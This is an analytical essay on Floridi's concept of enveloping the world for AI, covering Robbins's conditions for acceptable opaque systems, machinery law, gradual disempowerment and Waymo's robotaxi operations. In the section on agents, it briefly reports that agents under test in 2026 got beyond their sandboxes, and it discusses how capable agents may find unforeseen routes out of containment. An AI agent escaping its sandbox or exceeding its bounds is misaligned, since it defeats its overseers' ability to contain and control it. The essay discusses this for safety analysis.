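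Floridi also thinks AI could benefit democracy. It could make complicated political questions easier for the public to understand, bring more people into better-informed debates, and help identify where citizens agree, where they disagree and which compromises they might accept. He concludes that the restructuring will happen in any case, and that the question is how to manage it.

He gives no examples of either the harms or the gains, but they have different causes. The harms come from putting constitutive rules into systems that people have to use. A program that summarises a debate or finds common ground can work on what citizens have already said in their own words, without limiting what they can do. A government could therefore get most of the gains without making conduct computable, so the gains are a poor reason to accept the harms.

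### What enveloping needs from the infosphere

The dishwasher argument does not depend on a theory of information. Its premises are about skill, surroundings and cost, and they would hold even if Searle were right about everything and most of the world stayed offline.

Falling friction does help explain why envelopes spread. Once someone has made a detailed digital map of a building for one robot, the next robot can use a copy at almost no cost. Each new informational envelope in the same place can then cost less than the last.

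The idea of the infosphere adds the claim that envelopes join into one environment that nobody can leave. Floridi contrasts the control panel of a dishwasher, through which the machine enters its user's world, with a digital interface, through which the user enters the infosphere. A dishwasher's owner stays outside its envelope. In the 2014 book, Floridi writes that people live in a single infosphere with no "outside", and in his parable of the marriage between people and their technology, he adds that "divorce is not an option".

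In 2007, he suggested five signs that the infosphere was becoming people's only real environment:

- Batteries would last for about eight hours.
- People would be able to search for their glasses as they search for a library book.
- The average age of video-game players would rise.
- People would spend more time connected than asleep.
- A serious market in virtual goods would develop, with its own lawsuits and insurance.

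All five would support the modest claim, because they show how much people use digital systems. They wouldn't show that people can't stop, since someone who spends nine hours a day online may do so by choice.

Researchers could test whether envelopes have joined up by looking at what else fails when one thing fails. A washing machine still works when the dishwasher next to it breaks, so their envelopes are separate. But if a woman who loses her phone can't access her bank account, enter her office or board the bus, those three envelopes have become one for her.

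Researchers could test whether anyone can leave the infosphere by studying people who try. They could list tasks that hardly anyone can avoid, such as paying tax, seeing a doctor and renting a home, and count how many a person can still do without a phone or an online account. They could also measure how much extra time and money this takes, and repeat the study every few years. If the alternatives were disappearing or becoming much slower or more expensive, Floridi would have a strong case. If offices kept their counters and paper forms, and using them took little extra time or money, he would be wrong about those parts of life.

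Floridi also predicts a growing divide between people who can live in the infosphere and people who can't, and warns of "digital favelas", which suggests that the claim needs rewording. If the infosphere excludes some people, it has an outside. The claim and the prediction are compatible only if staying outside is possible but increasingly difficult, because shared places no longer provide for people who do. A man who carries only cash in a city where the buses take only cards is outside the digital payment system, so he has to walk.

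## The case for envelopes as a safeguard

Floridi uses envelopes to explain when machines succeed, whereas the philosopher Scott Robbins, in *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), uses them to decide when a machine is acceptable. Robbins is concerned with opaque systems, whose route from input to output nobody can follow. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives two reasons why almost every system trained on a large dataset is opaque. Such systems have too many connected parts for anyone to trace in practice. They also learn part of their program from the data, so even their developers may not know which parts came from people.

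Robbins thinks the common demand that opaque systems explain their decisions can be counterproductive. A program that classifies moles as malignant or harmless may be useful precisely because it doesn't rely on reasons a dermatologist could put into words. He would rather ask which decisions an opaque system may make. He argues that people may use such a system if they have enveloped it, which requires knowing some basic facts about it.

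### Five things to know about a machine

Robbins lists five properties:

- **Training data** are the examples the machine learned from. Programs that detect skin cancer learned mostly from pictures of fair skin and do poorly on darker skin. A clinic that knows this can test the program on darker skin first, or use it only for patients like those in the data.
- **Boundaries** are the situations the machine is expected to meet. A robotic vacuum cleaner stays on one floor of a home, which its owner can inspect for hazards. A robot that guided blind people around a city could meet almost anything.
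- **Inputs** are the data it receives, taken together. A driverless car combines the readings of many sensors, so the possible combinations are endless.
- **The function** is what the machine is for. Nobody can measure how well a machine works without knowing what it is supposed to do.
- **Outputs** are all the things it can do. A driverless car's function is to get from A to B, but its outputs include every turn and swerve, and driving at 200 miles per hour if the engine allows it.

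The mole classifier is Robbins's example of an acceptable opaque machine. It learned from pictures of moles, accepts only pictures of moles, and gives one of two answers. It can make only two kinds of error, missing a cancer or raising a false alarm, and a clinic can count both in a trial before relying on it.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is acceptable for a different reason. Robbins imagines connecting it to live security cameras all over the world. It would probably play badly, but it could still only produce a legal Go move. A machine's inputs don't affect its safety if none of its possible outputs can do harm.

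Robbins's example of an unacceptable machine is an imaginary robot that looks at patients arriving at a hospital, talks to them and decides their place in the queue. Its only output is that place, but a wrong one can kill someone. Its inputs are whatever sick people look like and say, and nobody can list all the possibilities. Robbins concedes that the robot might do less harm than human staff, but he thinks it would be next to impossible to show this, especially before hospitals started using it.

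Robbins also discusses Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. If Corti misses a cardiac arrest, he says, the caller is no worse off than without the software. This assumes that the operator listens as carefully as before. An operator who has learned to trust Corti might dismiss her own suspicion because the software has raised no alarm, which would leave the caller worse off. Researchers would have to study the operator to find out whether this happens, and none of the five properties covers her behavior.

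The five properties also fail to explain one of Robbins's own judgements. A bank could know all five for a program that approves or rejects loans, yet Robbins considers it unacceptable to refuse someone a loan without giving reasons. The loan program may be as well enveloped as the mole classifier, but a rejected applicant deserves an explanation, whereas a patient mainly needs the right diagnosis. Robbins accepts that his proposal doesn't settle which functions people should give to machines, so the envelope can only be one of several tests.

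### The dilemma, and the right to refuse

Robbins sees two possibilities when a machine has no envelope. One is that people may know too little about the machine to build an envelope for it. He puts digital assistants in this group, citing an Amazon Echo that recorded a couple's private conversation in 2018 and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said the device had misheard a series of commands, but other owners couldn't learn from that explanation how to prevent the same thing.

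Alternatively, people may know what the envelope would be but find it too expensive or impractical. Robbins's example is the driverless car. A full envelope would keep pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off the road, make every sign and lane marking transmit a signal, and prevent the cars from leaving the zone. He concludes that using the machine would be unethical in either case.

One objection to requiring envelopes is that it would stifle innovation. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, claimed in 2016 that critics of self-driving cars were "killing people" by delaying a technology that would save lives. Robbins replies that envelopes still allow many uses of AI, since spam filters, fraud detection and programs that analyse X-rays already have them. This doesn't answer Musk, because if driverless cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do, the benefits of those other uses wouldn't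 make up for the extra deaths caused by delay.

Robbins also overlooks a way to learn a machine's risks without listing its inputs. Insurers can estimate how often human drivers crash, although nobody can list every situation a driver may meet. A company can estimate the same rate for a self-driving car after enough miles on the road. But other road users bear the risk while the company collects this evidence, and they may not have agreed to it.

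Robbins admits that an envelope may itself be unethical. If governments spend their road budgets on infrastructure for driverless cars, people who can't afford such a car will have to drive on crumbling roads. If machines come to detect people through sensors implanted in their bodies, they won't detect anyone who refuses the implant. He therefore wants people to know, before a machine enters society, what envelope it would need, so that they can decide whether the envelope is worth it.

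This requirement responds to Floridi's complaint that people have been rearranging the world for machines mostly without noticing. But Robbins doesn't say who should have the power to refuse. A warehouse owner can weigh the cost of a robot-only floor because the owner pays for it. A published description of the envelope helps a cyclist who would lose a road to driverless cars only if she also gets a public hearing or a vote.

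A description also can't reveal slow changes in society. Robbins gives the example of guns, which people understand well and control directly, but which have still led to many deaths because they make killing quick and easy. Knowing all five properties of a machine would not have let anyone predict those deaths.

### Robot cells and machinery law

Industrial robot cells come close to what Robbins wants. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) revised its safety standard for them, ISO 10218-2, in February 2025. The standard covers limiting the space a robot can move in, safeguarding the area around it, and preventing people from becoming trapped inside.

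A robot's safety has to be judged for the whole "robot application". Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that this includes the tool on the end of the arm, the intended use, the task program and the workpiece. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" for a robot that works beside people, because only an application can be validated as collaborative. An arm that is safe when it hands a worker a box of tissues may not be safe when it hands over a hot metal bolt. Robbins makes a similar point about driverless cars. A program that counts passengers may be harmless on its own, but passengers need to know about the car as a whole.

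The standard can require so much because factories control who comes in. According to ISO, it covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people allowed inside are working adults. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists healthcare, consumer products and service robots that the public can reach among the uses the standard does not cover. A manufacturer can give part of its floor to a robot without depriving the public of anything, whereas fencing off a city pavement for robots would take it away from pedestrians.

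The European Union's Machinery Regulation, most of which applies from 20 January 2027, comes close to making envelopes a legal requirement. Control systems for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, such as those that keep learning, must not make the machines act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machines at all times. The task corresponds roughly to Robbins's function and the movement space to his boundaries.

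How much this protects people depends on how narrowly manufacturers define the task. Robbins thinks "wash dishes" is too vague for a humanoid robot, because it could include collecting dirty plates from around the house, putting them away and sweeping up broken glass. "Housework" would cover almost anything the robot did in a home.

The regulation also addresses Floridi's worry about people adjusting to machines. Manufacturers must reduce the strain on operators, taking into account principles such as avoiding a work pace set by the machine and monitoring that requires long concentration. A safety rule can therefore protect people from having to adapt to a machine, as well as from injury.

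### Declared operating conditions

Robbins complained in 2019 that Tesla didn't say where its cars should drive themselves. The company told drivers only to keep their hands on the wheel in case they had to take over, which requires long concentration. Engineers call the missing information the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which a developer has designed a driving system. It can include the type of road, speed, weather and time of day.

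Declared conditions avoid Robbins's dilemma because they restrict the car's use and leave the road unchanged. An operator can start on roads that are already simple instead of simplifying difficult ones. If the car drives only on motorways, where cyclists are already banned, nobody has to ban them from a city. The drawback is that people who live elsewhere don't get the service. The families in Floridi's village, for example, would go without a driverless school bus, though they would keep their lanes and their driver.

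Declaring the conditions in which a car may drive itself protects people only if something enforces them. If the conditions appear only in a manual, a driver can ignore them. Software can prevent the system from starting outside an approved area, but conditions can also change during a journey. If a car approved for clear weather runs into fog on a motorway, it has to detect the fog and either hand over to a driver who is ready or stop somewhere safe. So even with well-chosen restrictions, the car needs some ability to operate outside them.

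### A public authority builds its envelopes

The most detailed test of Robbins's five properties is *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021), which studied eight AI projects at the Danish Business Authority through interviews, documents and observation. The Authority registers companies and checks their annual statements.

One model checked whether documents had been signed. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, the model classified the toy as a signed document. The authority then added a filter to reject any picture that didn't show a paper document. The developers knew the model's purpose and training data, but they discovered that it needed this limit on its inputs only because somebody tried an absurd one.

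The authority also decided not to let its models learn continuously from new cases. Staff retrain them periodically instead, which takes time but lets people check the data first. The models need retraining because the world outside the envelope changes. One case worker recalled a period when many bakeries were committing fraud, but said that looking for bakeries no longer made sense because the fraud had moved to other kinds of business. A model trained only on the old cases would have kept flagging bakeries.

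For every model that deals with customers, a case worker makes the final check. Asatiani and colleagues describe this person as the final boundary of the envelope. This works well for signatures, because the case worker can see whether the page has one. It would work less well for a prediction that a company will go bankrupt, which nobody can verify by looking at a document. There, the human check may add little beyond a person's name on the machine's decision. One team leader said that the authority would legally have to justify only the human's decision in court, although it wanted to be able to explain the model's part too.

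The researchers chose the authority because it already had advanced AI skills and was committed to explaining its decisions. Their study shows that a capable and careful organisation can build such envelopes, but not that most organisations would. It also doesn't compare the number of mistakes with and without envelopes. Aalto University's *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety* recommends the approach to organisations in general, which goes further than this evidence.

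### General-purpose systems and agents

Robbins acknowledged that his requirements would rule out general AI, which would do many different tasks and accept unlimited inputs. He didn't see this as a serious drawback, because he thought such systems were "not even on the horizon" and pointed out that robots had only recently learned to open a door. Today's language models already have the features that troubled him, whether or not they count as general AI. They accept any text, can produce any text, and serve purposes that their developers never listed. Their outputs can also injure people, for example those who follow bad medical advice, whereas AlphaGo's moves have no effect outside the game.

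One solution is to apply the five properties to each product instead of the underlying model. Suppose a hospital uses a language model only to draft appointment letters. The software gives the model a name, a date and a clinic, and a clerk approves each letter. The hospital knows the function, inputs, outputs and boundaries, even though it knows little about the training data. But it has given up most of what makes the model useful. If it later wants an assistant that can answer any question from any patient, that assistant will be much like the triage robot.

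The problem is greater for AI agents, in which a model also takes actions such as running programs or sending emails. Developers can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with access only to the files, programs and connections they allow. This applies the lesson of AlphaGo, since an agent with no connection to an email account can't send emails from it. Shared infrastructure could help where agents from many companies interact. For example, if every agent carried an identifier linked to a responsible company, a bank could refuse agents without one and know which company to contact when something went wrong.

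A sandbox is harder to rely on than the border wire around a lawn, because a robotic mower doesn't search for gaps in the wire. An agent that can write software may try many routes to its goal, including some that its developers overlooked. In 2026, AI agents under test reached systems outside their intended bounds, and their developers' description of the envelope was wrong.

Capable agents therefore reverse part of Floridi's trade-off. They may need less enveloping to succeed but more to be safe, because a sandbox that contained an earlier agent may not contain a more capable one. Developers would have to retest the envelope with each new model.

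Robbins accepts that some machines have unlimited inputs, but he requires their outputs to be harmless whatever the input. A general-purpose system can't meet this requirement unless someone narrows what it can do, as the hospital does with its appointment letters. His demand that people describe the envelope before deployment is still useful for such systems, provided that someone also tests whether the system stays within it. A company that can't establish what an agent can reach can still withhold the password to the payroll system.

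## The case that envelopes pull the world away from human needs

An envelope can be safe and still leave people worse off, as pedestrians would be if a city fenced off its pavements for robots. Critics of enveloping worry about such losses, which can build up even when every machine works as intended.

### The inflexible spouse

In *The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi illustrates the worry with a parable about a marriage between A, who stands for AI, and H, who stands for the people who use it. Both want the relationship to work. A does more and more around the house but is stubborn, intolerant of mistakes and unlikely to change. H is adaptable, but also increasingly lazy and dependent on A. H therefore makes all the adjustments, and A ends up shaping the household without meaning to.

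An inflexible computer system can make people adapt to it without intending to. If a program accepts dates in only one format, the user has to retype a date entered in another. Floridi expects most readers to remember doing something in a silly way because a computer system allowed no other.

Floridi illustrates where enveloping could lead with a house rebuilt for a robot vacuum cleaner, with round walls and furniture on legs high enough for the robot to pass underneath. He admits he wishes his own house suited his Roomba better. He adds that most people already live in "squarish boxes" because of earlier machines. Igloos and medieval towers are round, but bricks and the circular saw are better suited to straight lines.

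The historical claim is doubtful, since people built rectangular rooms thousands of years before mechanical saws existed. The example also shows that builders' tools can shape a setting without anyone losing much. Few people mind a square room, and bookcases fit more easily in one.

Floridi treats this as a risk that people can manage. They can reject the worst distortions, tolerate those that are temporary or matter little, and design technology that requires less adjustment from its users. He dismisses the idea of machines seizing power, writing that "no artificial Spartacus" will lead an uprising. But in his 2011 editorial, he called enveloping "robust, cumulative and progressively refining", so he expects the adjustments to add up.

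The parable leaves out how the burden of adjusting is shared. H puts up with A and gets the housework done in return. In a society, the people who adjust to a machine are often not the ones who gain from it, as when a cyclist loses a road to other people's driverless cars.

### When ends follow means

H still wants a clean house and changes only how to get one. The political theorist Langdon Winner described a deeper change, in which people come to want different things. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he called this "reverse adaptation" and defined it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

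Winner thinks that people in large technical systems rarely start with a goal, choose a tool to achieve it and judge the result against that goal. Most people enter such a system at only one point, usually as consumers, who enjoy the product but have no say in its goals or design. Their own goals then adapt to what the system offers. The wish to move about becomes a wish for a car, and the wish to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. People who want cars also acquire an interest in keeping up the roads.

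Measurement can change goals too. Winner describes American pupils who spent much of their last year at school practising for multiple-choice college entrance exams. Some people feared that basic writing skills were declining because the exams didn't test them. These exams are an example of an informational envelope, because the scoring machine couldn't judge an essay and so pupils had to answer with pencil marks in squares.

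Winner also recalls an interviewer who came to ask about his attitudes to the gas company. He had strong views on the private ownership of utilities, but the form had no way to record them, just as the parking permit form had no option for the applicant who neither owned nor rented her home. The interviewer's questions also led Winner to form opinions about the company that he hadn't held before.

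In Winner's account, people still make decisions at every stage, and he doesn't claim that technology has escaped their control. He compares them to a driver whose steering no longer works as expected. He finds it hard to see how people could avoid reverse adaptation in the long run, but he doesn't call it inevitable. His evidence consists of examples, and he doesn't measure how common the change is.

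Reverse adaptation is also hard to distinguish from learning to want something better. A woman who never missed having a telephone until she got one has adjusted her goals to the available means, but she may be right to want it. One way to tell the difference is to ask what the old goal was for. Schools teach writing so that people can explain themselves, so a pupil who scores well but can't write a clear letter has lost something, even if she is delighted with her score. A satisfaction survey could miss that loss.

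### People as ends or as means

Alessandro Blasimme, another contributor to the Syndicate discussion, finds in Floridi's 2023 book the ethical question of whether human wellbeing is the purpose of enveloping or people are also a means of carrying it out. The question echoes Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means.

For Blasimme, enveloping goes beyond tags and border wires. It includes reorganising healthcare so that AI can deliver key services, and reforming ethical norms and regulations so that people trust AI's decisions and see them as legitimate. Changing the norms poses a particular danger because people need those norms to object to the other changes.

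In two of Floridi's examples from 2014, people serve as means to an end. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, people do tasks that computers can't, such as transcribing recordings. In the other example, a program trying to open an online account meets a puzzle designed to keep programs out. It passes the puzzle to people, who solve it for a reward without knowing what they are helping with. The puzzle-solvers have the stronger complaint because they can't consent to something they don't know about, whereas the website's workers know what the task is and can turn it down.

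In his reply, Floridi calls the Kantian reading "correct and illuminating". He contrasts enveloping with the philosopher Martin Heidegger's "enframing", a way of seeing everything as raw material to exploit. Enframing changes how people see a forest, for example, whereas enveloping changes the forest itself. He hopes people can shape their future through "better enveloping and better enframing".

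This leaves open whether people are currently ends or means, and who would make the enveloping better. Blasimme suspects that Floridi's questioning never goes as far as stopping the process. Floridi makes this suspicion more plausible in his reply to Durante, where he calls the pressure to make natural environments artificial "relentless". If the pressure is relentless, he needs to explain why designers would resist it.

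### Harm without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, explain how such pressure can do harm. They argue that most discussions of AI risk cover only misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. But a technology can also cause harm by changing people's circumstances and incentives, which they call structural risk.

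Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent account, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the First World War and widen it. Historians still debate this, but if it is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe while working just as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

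They also discuss a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure, as more cautious engineers would have been, to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

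The crash was partly an accident and partly a bad decision, so asking whether any harm had structural causes is more useful than treating "structural" harm as a separate category. If incentives caused the harm, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend rules or norms that change everyone's behaviour together. In that case, Floridi's remedy of better design is incomplete, because a company that designs for people may lose business to one that doesn't.

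### A test for drift

People constantly rearrange the world, and much of what they lose in the process is trivial or temporary. A change counts as drift from human needs only if it meets four conditions:

1. People made the change so that a machine could work, and wouldn't have made it otherwise.
2. It costs some people something they need, such as medical care, a way to travel or a say in decisions about them.
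3. Those people didn't choose the change and can't reasonably avoid it.
4. The loss lasts, or grows as similar changes add up.

A house with round walls built to suit a Roomba doesn't meet the four conditions if the homeowner chose them. The square room doesn't either, since it deprives nobody of anything they need. The Uber crash was far worse than both, but it was a different kind of harm because nobody had altered the street to suit the car. A permanent ban on bicycles to make way for driverless cars would meet all four conditions for someone who had no other way to get to work.

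Some cases are harder to judge because the motives are mixed. A bus company that stops accepting cash may want a simpler ticket machine, but it may also want faster boarding and fewer robberies. The test is whether the company would have kept cash if a cheap machine could have handled it. If so, the machine's limits are the reason a passenger with only cash can't ride.

A change can meet all four conditions and still do more good than harm. Card-only buses, for example, may save thousands of passengers a few minutes a day. The test identifies who the change harms, but people still have to decide whether the benefits to others justify that harm.

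### The incentive at each step

Well-meaning people might cause drift. Suppose a clinic wants a booking program. The cheapest one can't follow a rambling phone call, so patients have to choose their problem from a fixed list on a website. A program that could follow the call would cost more, so the clinic buys the cheaper one and leaves the patients to adapt.

Most patients manage well with the website, but 200 can't use it, because they have no internet connection, can't read the screen or have symptoms that aren't on the list. Suppose closing the desk would cost each of them £500 a year in delays, extra travel and worse health, or £100,000 altogether. If the clinic saves the full £60,000 and the other patients are no better or worse off, closing the desk does £40,000 more harm than good. The clinic still has a financial reason to close it, because the £100,000 doesn't appear in its accounts.

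The clinic might keep the desk open at first to give patients a choice. The desk costs £6 per patient if all 10,000 use it, but £120 for each of the remaining 500 once 9,500 have switched to the website. Every patient who switches for convenience therefore weakens the case for keeping the desk for the 200 who depend on it.

Competition makes it harder for these patients to go elsewhere. If one clinic keeps its desk after the others in the city close theirs, it will attract the patients who take up the most staff time, and its costs will rise. Winner reports a similar argument from Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technological society. Ellul thought that nobody is strictly obliged to become the kind of person a technological society favours, but that people who refuse will be at a disadvantage whenever they compete with those who conform.

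Other changes then make the loss last. The clinic turns the reception area into a treatment room, and the local pharmacy and hospital adopt the same list of symptoms. Reopening the desk now costs more than keeping it would have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another cause, "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people who expect machines to take over a task invest less in learning to do it themselves, which makes the takeover more likely. Reverse adaptation may also prevent complaints, since patients who have never spoken to a receptionist may not think to ask for one.

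The process can stop at any of these points. A regulator could require every clinic to keep a staffed phone line, so that no clinic would lose business to rivals by keeping one. A hospital that ran the clinic might notice that badly booked patients later arrived in its emergency department, and pay for the desk to save money. Wealthier patients might pay extra to talk to a person, although this would do little for the poor patients among the 200.

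### From inconvenience to catastrophe

The clinic's 200 patients may suffer serious harm, but the clinic doesn't endanger humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their premise is that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human labour and thought. A state that needs taxpayers, workers and soldiers has a reason to educate people and listen to them.

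If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikes achieve little when an employer can run the business without the strikers, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please voters. Failures in one system can spread to the others, for example when companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states" as a supporting example, because their governments live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens.

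"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over what the economy produces and how the state acts. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

Enveloping appears most clearly in the argument about law. If AI systems came to draft and interpret most legislation, they might "optimize for machine-compatibility over human understanding", and citizens would need AI to find out what the law required of them. The legal system would then be an informational envelope that everyone had to live in.

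Getting from the clinic to a catastrophe takes several further premises, and enveloping supplies few of them.

| Further premise | What enveloping contributes |
|---|---|
| AI replaces people in most work, including management and government | Part of it, since altered settings let machines take over more tasks |
| Institutions serve people mainly because they depend on them | Nothing, since this is a claim about politics and economics |
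| Votes, laws and protests can't make up for the lost dependence | A little, if laws and public services become too hard to use without a machine |
| Failures in the economy, culture and the state make each other worse | A little, if separate envelopes join up |
| The loss becomes permanent and severe enough to threaten survival | A little, since altered settings can be expensive to restore |

The premise about replacement fits badly with Floridi's account of AI. His machines are narrow and need people to build their envelopes, load their racks and do the tasks they can't. A household like that of A and H depends on H as well as on A. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI that can do nearly all cognitive work better than people, which would have much less need for an altered world. As AI becomes more capable, their scenario becomes more plausible but has less to do with enveloping. Narrow machines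 could displace most workers only if people built envelopes for most of the economy, including jobs such as management that nobody has yet managed to envelop.

The premise about institutions is also open to doubt. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, though pensioners do vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These examples suggest that deliberate control can survive when a state depends less on its people's labour, at least if good institutions are already in place. They don't show that it would survive if AI also replaced officials, judges and soldiers.

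Severe poverty requires the further assumption that people who lose their jobs have no other income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the scenario as a chain in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. The last step depends on this assumption, so the paper suggests managing much of the risk by making sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues reply to such proposals that people who live on state support have less power over the state. A generous basic income could therefore prevent absolute disempowerment but still leave people relatively disempowered.

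### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so he expects the future to include conflict, reversals and large differences between countries. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

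The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their wealth to weaken opposition, and that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. But they give little reason to think that opposition would fail in every country. Jedlička's case has a similar gap, since his historical parallels, which he calls "mainly heuristic", can't show that opposition would succeed.

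Resistance is more likely to succeed early. Workers can win a strike while their employer still needs them, and voters can protect a public service more easily before the office closes. But at that stage, few people have lost anything. At the clinic, 200 patients out of 10,000 would have to persuade the rest to pay for a desk that most of them no longer use.

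## Whether robots and driverless cars still need a changed world

Builders design flats for human bodies and eyes, so a guest in an unfamiliar flat can find the light switch, open the fridge and climb the stairs without instructions. A robot that could see, climb and grip as well as the guest could use any flat without alterations. As in the hospital example, developing that ability once becomes cheaper than altering the buildings when there are enough buildings.

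Walking robots are a small example of how a more capable robot can need less enveloping. *Towards Robotic Things in Society* (Loke, 2019) describes Temi, a wheeled robot that can follow its owner around a shopping centre carrying the bags but needs mainly flat floors. Four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot can cross uneven ground. A town would have to add ramps to use Temi robots everywhere, but could leave most of its steps alone if it used Spots instead.

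The argument is weaker where a setting depends on human understanding. A police officer who holds up a palm at a green light expects drivers to know that the palm overrides the light. A camera can detect the hand, but the car also has to stop and wait until the officer waves it on. To operate in an unaltered world, a machine needs a good deal of this shared knowledge as well as limbs and sensors.

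Forecasts in Floridi's 2019 editorial help to decide between the two views. He wrote that driverless cars would "become a commodity the day we can successfully envelop the environment around them". For the home, he expected boxes that iron and fold clothes, and he strongly doubted that the future lay with androids.

### Where driverless cars run

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It was providing 500,000 trips a week by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). On 1 September it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, and it now serves 13 metropolitan areas. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet and service area in most of them. The table combines these estimates with the driverless mileage that Waymo publishes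 for its five longest-running areas.

| Area | Cars, September 2026 | Service area (sq km) | Driverless miles to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | More than 1,200 | More than 860 | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 310 | 67.1 million |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | More than 900 | 92.1 million |
| Austin | More than 300 | More than 390 | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | More than 200 | More than 260 | 8.6 million |

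Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the whole fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by the end of November. Stumpf (2026) describes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* a plan to more than quadruple that number within about a year, although the information comes from unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor.

Driverless cars are not yet a commodity. Waymo runs a taxi service and doesn't sell its cars to the public, and its 4,488 cars are a tiny fleet in a country with nearly 300 million vehicles. Nobody has enveloped the streets and driverless cars are still uncommon, so Floridi's sentence has not turned out false. But a reader of the editorial would not have expected half a million trips a week on ordinary city streets. Floridi's example of a plausible place for a driverless vehicle was an airport, while the largest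 fleet now works in and around San Francisco, among cyclists, trams and double-parked vans.

Floridi's doubts that a driverless school bus could serve his village have held up better. Waymo's 13 areas are all large cities, and most have mild winters. Denver gets heavy snow, one of the conditions Floridi thought would stop a driverless bus, so Waymo's first winter of service there will test his view. Country lanes without a satellite signal remain untested.

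Floridi also wrote that engineers were building autonomous vehicles by "removing the driving seat altogether" and rethinking the car along with its environment. Most of Waymo's cars are Jaguar SUVs that still have a driver's seat and a steering wheel. The company added sensors and a computer to an existing car and put it on existing streets.

### The road, the map and the remote helper

Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect the same lights, kerbs and pedestrians that a human driver sees, so they don't need dedicated lanes or transmitters in the traffic lights. The service is also growing faster than any city could rebuild its streets, which is further evidence that it doesn't depend on roadworks. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that in October 2026 the company was adding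 about 650 square kilometres of service area within a week.

Waymo's cars do have an informational envelope, because they travel only on roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The maps record the positions of lanes, kerbs, crossings and signals, so the software can compare what the sensors detect with what should be there. A human driver can manage without such a map, but it is hard to tell from outside whether Waymo's cars could, because the company doesn't offer rides on unmapped roads. Tesla says its cars don't need such maps, which would make its service a good test, but in May 2026 that service was still far smaller than Waymo's.

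A map of this sort takes nothing from other road users, because the company leaves the street exactly as it was.

Waymo also restricts where and when its cars run. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater, slowed down and drove on into it. Waymo's first remedy, applied to the whole fleet the same day, was to keep its cars out of more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded fast road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The company did this by changing its weather controls and maps, without any change to the drains. It later suspended service in Atlanta during flash floods, which left passengers without rides in bad weather but didn't stop anyone else from using the roads.

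Some restrictions come from regulators. In August 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into new parts of the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company's next filing listed 18 counties, up from five. The filing doesn't show that the cars became able to drive in 13 more counties, or that they carried passengers in all of them.

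Finally, people help the cars from a distance. When a Waymo car can't work out how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the situation and suggests an answer that the software can accept or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Other companies let remote staff do more. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office's report on seven American operators.

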